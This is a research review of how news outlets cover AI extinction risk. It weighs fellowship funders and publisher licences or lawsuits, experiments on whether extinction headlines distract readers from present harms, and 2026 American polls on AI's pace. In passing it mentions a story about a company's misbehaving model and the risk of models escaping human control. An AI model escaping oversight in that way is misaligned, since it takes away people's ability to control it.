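| Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest funder | Gave Tarbell $23.1 million by 2026; its founder invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival | Not mentioned in either published account of the disclosure |

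Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates the institute's gift to 2024, so NBC could have disclosed it from the start. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* gives only Tarbell's range for the amount, $100,000 to $1 million, because the institute's latest tax filing stopped at the end of 2023.

NBC's corrected article met the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's recommendation, since the story mentions the institute. The institute's gift to Tarbell is only 0.6% of the money on Manifund's list. The recommendation doesn't cover Coefficient Giving unless the story mentions it, although Coefficient Giving gave about 150 times as much and its founder had invested in a competitor of the company being criticized. Coefficient Giving gave some of that money after the article was published, but it was already Tarbell's largest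 donor.

None of this makes the story wrong. OpenAI complained about the funding but did not dispute the facts of the reported threats. Readers need to know much less about who pays a reporter when a story rests on documents than when it rests on the reporter's choice of experts.

Crosson called the complaint an attempt to discredit independent reporting. Tani thought editors should still hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Both points seem right. Tani disclosed that Semafor had briefly had a Tarbell fellow itself. A media ethics specialist he asked about the arrangement declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

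### Licences and lawsuits

News companies also have direct commercial dealings with the companies they cover. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using millions of its articles to train AI. It sought "billions of dollars" in damages and the destruction of models, according to CJR's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn't the whole story* (2024). By 2026 the newspaper had spent more than $28 million on the case, according to Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of seeking an "undeserved payday".

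Other publishers have licensed their work to OpenAI, including the Associated Press in 2023 and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, in 2024. In 2025 Axios accepted money from OpenAI to open local newsrooms. The three news reports about Coxon's resignation that were compared earlier therefore all came from organisations that had done business with OpenAI, one of the two companies he accused.

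It isn't obvious how a licensing deal or a lawsuit would affect coverage of extinction risk. Publishers that license their work to OpenAI and those that sue it for payment both have a reason to want it to prosper. In September 2026 the Times's chief executive said that AI companies "have to pay us" (Katz, 2026, *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies*). The next month the newspaper joined a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Publishers who hope for years of licence fees would gain little from a halt to AI. A lawsuit seems more likely to encourage stories about copyright, or about OpenAI's bad behaviour in general, than about extinction risk.

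A tie doesn't guarantee friendly treatment. The Journal broke the story in which Coxon accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Seattle Times and Newsday were among the first newsrooms in the Lenfest programme that OpenAI funds, but they still sued the company in *Seattle Times v. OpenAI* (2026). Mother Jones published its hostile profile of accelerationists before the magazine's publisher sued OpenAI in 2024 (ABC News, *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*), so the lawsuit can't explain the profile's hostility.

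### Do such ties predict tone?

No published study seems to test whether a newsroom's grants, licences or lawsuits predict how it covers AI. The Washington Examiner came closest by reading articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics and that many of the angles were popular with effective altruists.

But it gives no counts and doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters. Critics focused on AI's present harms also raise most of the topics it lists, such as deepfakes, biased models, cheating and data centres' energy use, and newspapers cover them heavily anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have interviewed, says they often ask better and more critical questions than their senior colleagues. He isn't neutral either, because he gave Tarbell $10,000, which was among the gifts it returned.

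Vicsek and colleagues found the Times more negative than the Journal in 2021–22, before the Times sued OpenAI or the Journal's owner signed a licence with it. A researcher who compared only their current coverage might wrongly blame the lawsuit for the difference.

A better test would compare changes over time. Suppose the share of AI articles that are negative rises from 40% to 42% at newspapers that sign a licence, and from 40% to 48% at similar newspapers that don't. The estimated effect of the licence is 2 − 8 = −6 percentage points. This estimate could still be misleading if publishers sign because they were already becoming more favourable to AI.

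Researchers could also study the effect of Tarbell's fellowships, because fellows arrive in September and usually leave in May. Coders could use the argument checklist to mark articles on the same events by fellows and their colleagues, with the writers' names removed. Researchers could also check whether a newsroom's other reporters change their coverage while a fellow is there.

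## Experiments and polls on what coverage does to audiences

Polls alone can't show whether news coverage changes people's minds, because people choose what they read. Suppose 500 people in a town of 1,000 already worry about AI, and 400 of them read a story in the local paper about Corvane's misbehaving model, along with 100 of the other residents. Even if the story changes nobody's mind, a pollster would find that 80% of its readers worry about AI, compared with 20% of everyone else.

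If a researcher randomly assigns people to read a story or not, both groups start with about the same share of people worried about AI. Any later gap too large to be chance can be attributed to the story. Repeating a poll after a big news event can't isolate the effect of coverage, because other things always happen between the polls.

### The claim that extinction stories distract

Researchers have used this method to test the claim by critics focused on present harms that talk of extinction is a distraction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Intercept made a similar charge after Coxon's resignation. The claim could mean that readers worry less about biased software after reading about extinction, or that the topic takes up limited time in newsrooms and legislatures.

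Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

Each study had four groups. Three read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI as a catastrophic risk, one on its present harms and one on its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

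Participants then rated extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's "capability", or how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings.

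| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
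| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would probably meet that threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

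The headlines raised people's ratings of catastrophe by 0.28 on the five-point scale, as if 28 in every 100 people had moved up one point. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Seven of the table's ten rows concern present harms, and ratings rose in six of them, though only one rise is clearly more than chance.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants and found a small rise, but its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. So the headlines may have slightly reduced how serious present harms seemed, but by much less than critics of extinction coverage suggest.

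The experiments give less support to the other published conclusion, that people worry much more about present harms than about extinction. Gilardi says this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Participants rated extinction-type outcomes as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact, and a ten-point scale has little room to show how much worse everyone's death would be than widespread bias. The ratings therefore can't show which danger people would want governments to deal with first.

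### What five headlines can't test

Participants read the headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. By February 2024, the control group had also had a year of exposure to real news coverage of AI extinction risk. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines, which could be much smaller than the effect of the earlier coverage.

Headlines also contain warnings without the reasoning behind them. An experiment could test the effect of that reasoning by giving people longer texts, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did with AI experts. Each expert read one randomly chosen passage, which could be the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about AI's goals, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older essay mostly about other technologies, or a Wired story that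 mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI. Repeating this with general readers would show whether an article that explains the argument affects them more than one that only quotes a worried scientist.

The experiments don't test accelerationist arguments either. The headlines about AI's benefits come closest, but a story about AI finding a new drug isn't an argument that delay would cause deaths or let China take the lead.

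The most important limit of this result is that people can raise one rating without lowering another. Someone can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point and treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says that questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention remain open.

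*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim about institutions into steps. Critics say that extinction talk has raised investment in AI and made technology executives more prominent in the debate. For each supposed effect, the paper examines whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development then caused the worry. The paper accepts that extinction talk could distract if it is abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down present harms.

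Arvind Narayanan, who made the distraction argument to the BBC in 2023, has since said he was wrong. He had changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published, and he doesn't think events have supported the claim about policy either. He thinks people working on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 order, though the two groups are generally unwilling to work together.

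There is little evidence on whether news sites' coverage of extinction crowds out their coverage of other AI dangers. In the first half of 2023, coverage of the other dangers grew faster, which suggests that it was not crowded out. But nobody knows how much more news sites would have written about those dangers if the pause letter had never appeared.

### An early experiment with a whole article

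*From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, used an article instead of headlines. Obozintsev first coded 64 American news stories and found that most presented AI as social progress, while about a third used a "Pandora's box" frame, in which the technology runs out of control.

Obozintsev then made four edited versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions. In the social-progress version, the software helps doctors find better treatments. In the Pandora's box version, insurers might use it to raise the fees of customers who seem to be getting depressed. The third version contained both sets of passages, and the fourth had only the neutral introduction. In March 2018, each of 176 students read one version and answered questions.

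Neither frame had a detectable effect by itself. The two together produced more hope and enthusiasm (p = 0.03), perhaps because an article that also covers the dangers seems more credible about the benefits. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Obozintsev tested three effects on each of twelve outcomes, so one or two results would probably pass the 5% threshold even if the articles had no effect. Each version also had only about 44 students, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as those Hoes and Gilardi found.

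The version students read made no detectable difference to how worried they were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. This is weak evidence about the effect of extinction stories, because the Pandora's box version was about privacy and unfair treatment. When asked what AI made them think of, most students mentioned a threat to humanity, often with robots or the *Terminator* films, whichever version they had read. Journalists who cover extinction risk are writing for people who already have a picture of it, mostly from films.

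### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

About two weeks after Coxon resigned, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

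People who answer that AI is developing "too fast" may be afraid of different things. The AP's own story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), introduces the result with the risk that powerful models could escape human control. But it also quotes a truck driver from Minnesota whose main worry is self-driving trucks, and the poll would count his answer the same as MIRI's.

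Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 people a more specific question that month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. The question was about what AI "could potentially" do, and people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. The same people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%).

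Other questions produce much lower figures. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that summer, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. So only about 2% thought extinction likely and listed AI, and roughly two-thirds of those who listed AI didn't think it was likely to cause extinction.

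News reports can overstate such results. A Politico poll in September found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The technology site Futurism reported this under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The poll asked people how likely they thought a disaster was, not how afraid they were, and the article gives no earlier figure to support "now".

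### How wording changes the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that recruited people at random. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned or more excited, and offered a middle answer. 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% took the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% good. A reporter could therefore cite a sound survey to say that one American in eleven is positive about AI, or that one in three is.

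All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI. Four of them took place before Coxon resigned, so Americans already disliked AI before his warning. But Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

Questions about pace vary even more. Besides the autumn polls, the table includes three from before September: a February survey in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a May poll by YouGov (2026), and a Fox News poll of voters from December 2025.

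| Poll | Date | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Pace, with "not sure" allowed | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| YouGov | May 2026 | Pace | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| Politico, reported by Landymore | September 2026 | Whether AI is now advanced enough to pause development | 48% agreed |
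| AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | September 2026 | Pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Four options for what companies should do | 30% stop until somebody can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

Hardly anyone says that AI is developing too slowly. But when a Fox News poll gave a reason for speed, about a fifth of respondents chose that option. In the Politico poll, 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted companies to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Continuing isn't the same as accelerating, and these polls differ in other ways, so they don't prove that accelerationist arguments persuade people. But they suggest that answers to a question about pace alone are a poor guide to what people would think after hearing those arguments, which news reports often leave out. A pollster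 could test this by mentioning China to a random half of the sample.

### Before and after September 2026

The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked Americans before and after the resignation whether AI would do more harm or good in their daily lives. The share expecting more harm went from 55% in March to 53% in September, while the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. With samples of this size, a change of up to about four points could be chance, so there is no sign that the wave of coverage made Americans more negative on this question. They could still have become more afraid of extinction, which the question didn't cover.

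The larger change came in the year before March, when the share expecting more harm rose 11 points, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

AP-NORC's 64% is almost the same as Pew's 63% from February, but AP-NORC's published results include no "not sure" group. Excluding unsure respondents from Pew's survey raises the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly to 75%. Concern therefore either stayed the same or fell, depending on whether those respondents are counted, but neither conclusion is safe because the polls used different questions.

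Other results suggest that worry did grow. In late September, YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov recruits from people who sign up for its panel, a method Roser excluded because it can give badly biased results. Pew surveyed 5,273 randomly recruited adults in mid-October, and *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more of them worried about AI moving too fast.

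News coverage is only one possible cause of such a rise:

- **Direct use.** About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so many people can judge AI from their own experience.
- **Jobs.** The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll.
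- **Data centres.** In a survey in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.
- **Social media.** Coxon's posts reached many people on X without any help from a newspaper.

People learn about jobs and data centres partly from the news, so these causes aren't fully separate from coverage. But some of Pew's findings fit them better than they fit extinction stories. Negative expectations rose sharply for AI's effects on the environment and on schools, and young adults drove the increase.
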